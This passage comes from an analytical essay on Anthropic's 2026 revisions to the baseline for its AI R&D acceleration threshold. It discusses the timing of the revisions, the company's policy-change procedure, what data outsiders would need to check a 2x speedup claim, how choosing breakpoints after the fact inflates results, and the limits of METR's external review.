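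Anthropic changed its baseline twice in 2026. The first change took effect on 2 April, the month when Claude Mythos Preview raised the question of whether the trend had bent, and the second on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the company's August risk report. According to SiliconANGLE, that report found that the threshold had not been met but said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Outsiders can't tell whether the April wording would have given a different answer, because Anthropic has published neither its estimate of the no-AI pace nor its earlier record.

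Although the timing of the July revision looks awkward, Anthropic attributes the change to issues that came up in discussion of the threshold, and it published its reasons with the new wording.

thezvi expects that if a frontier company technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, it will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He doesn't want to ban changes, since a company that could never loosen its rules would avoid writing strict ones. But he thinks the bar should be much higher than it is, particularly when a pending event prompts the change, and that companies should accept some real costs to honour rules they have come to think mistaken.

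Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy is fairly undemanding. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not have to give advance notice or carry out an assessment under the old wording.

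A company could add both with little extra work. It could announce a new baseline some months before using it, and report its speedup against the old and new baselines during the overlap. If the company had crossed the threshold on the old baseline but not on the new one, readers would see that the change mattered and could judge the reasons for it.

### What outsiders would need to check a claim

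An outsider checking a 2x claim under Anthropic's rule would need the record pace and its dates, the expected no-AI pace and how the company estimated it, the current or forecast pace, and the evidence about AI's share. The record pace needs to be precise, because a difference of half a point can decide whether a company has reached 2x.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. Anthropic's outside reviewers, for example, may not disclose a model's size or cost. But a company could set effective compute in a reference year to 1 and publish only the growth since then, with separate lines for compute and software. Rivals would learn roughly how fast the company was moving but not the size of its models. METR has recommended that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and its spending on the various inputs to AI R&D, which would be a first step. Both measures could show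 signs of acceleration earlier than a benchmark index would.

Publishing the breakpoint in advance would make the figures harder to manipulate. An analyst who looks at all the data before picking when the new pace began will tend to find a speedup, because chance makes some dates look better than others. In Epoch AI's scores for Claude models, moving two dates changes the result from 0.9x to 1.7x. A company could avoid this by naming the date, such as the release of a particular model, before the results come in. If it doesn't know when the pace will change, it can publish the search method instead, including the penalty for adding a bend. It should also report results for a range of dates, as METR did for Anthropic.

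External review helps where publication is impossible, though existing reviews have limits. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it did not ask for any redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a general veto. It released two versions of the review, one of Anthropic's report as originally received and one that allowed for the company's expected corrections, and it recommends the first. Readers can compare them to see which objections METR dropped because Anthropic planned to revise its report.

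METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low but thought the report's evidence did not adequately show this. METR based its view partly on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated research in any risky field during months of public use. Reviewers won't have evidence from public use for internal models, which are sometimes Anthropic's most capable.

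Anthropic's policy has stronger rules for independence. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. But the policy requires a review only when Anthropic has judged that a model crossed the threshold, and a generous baseline would do the most harm when Anthropic judges that a model has not. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in that case. According to thezvi, it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway.
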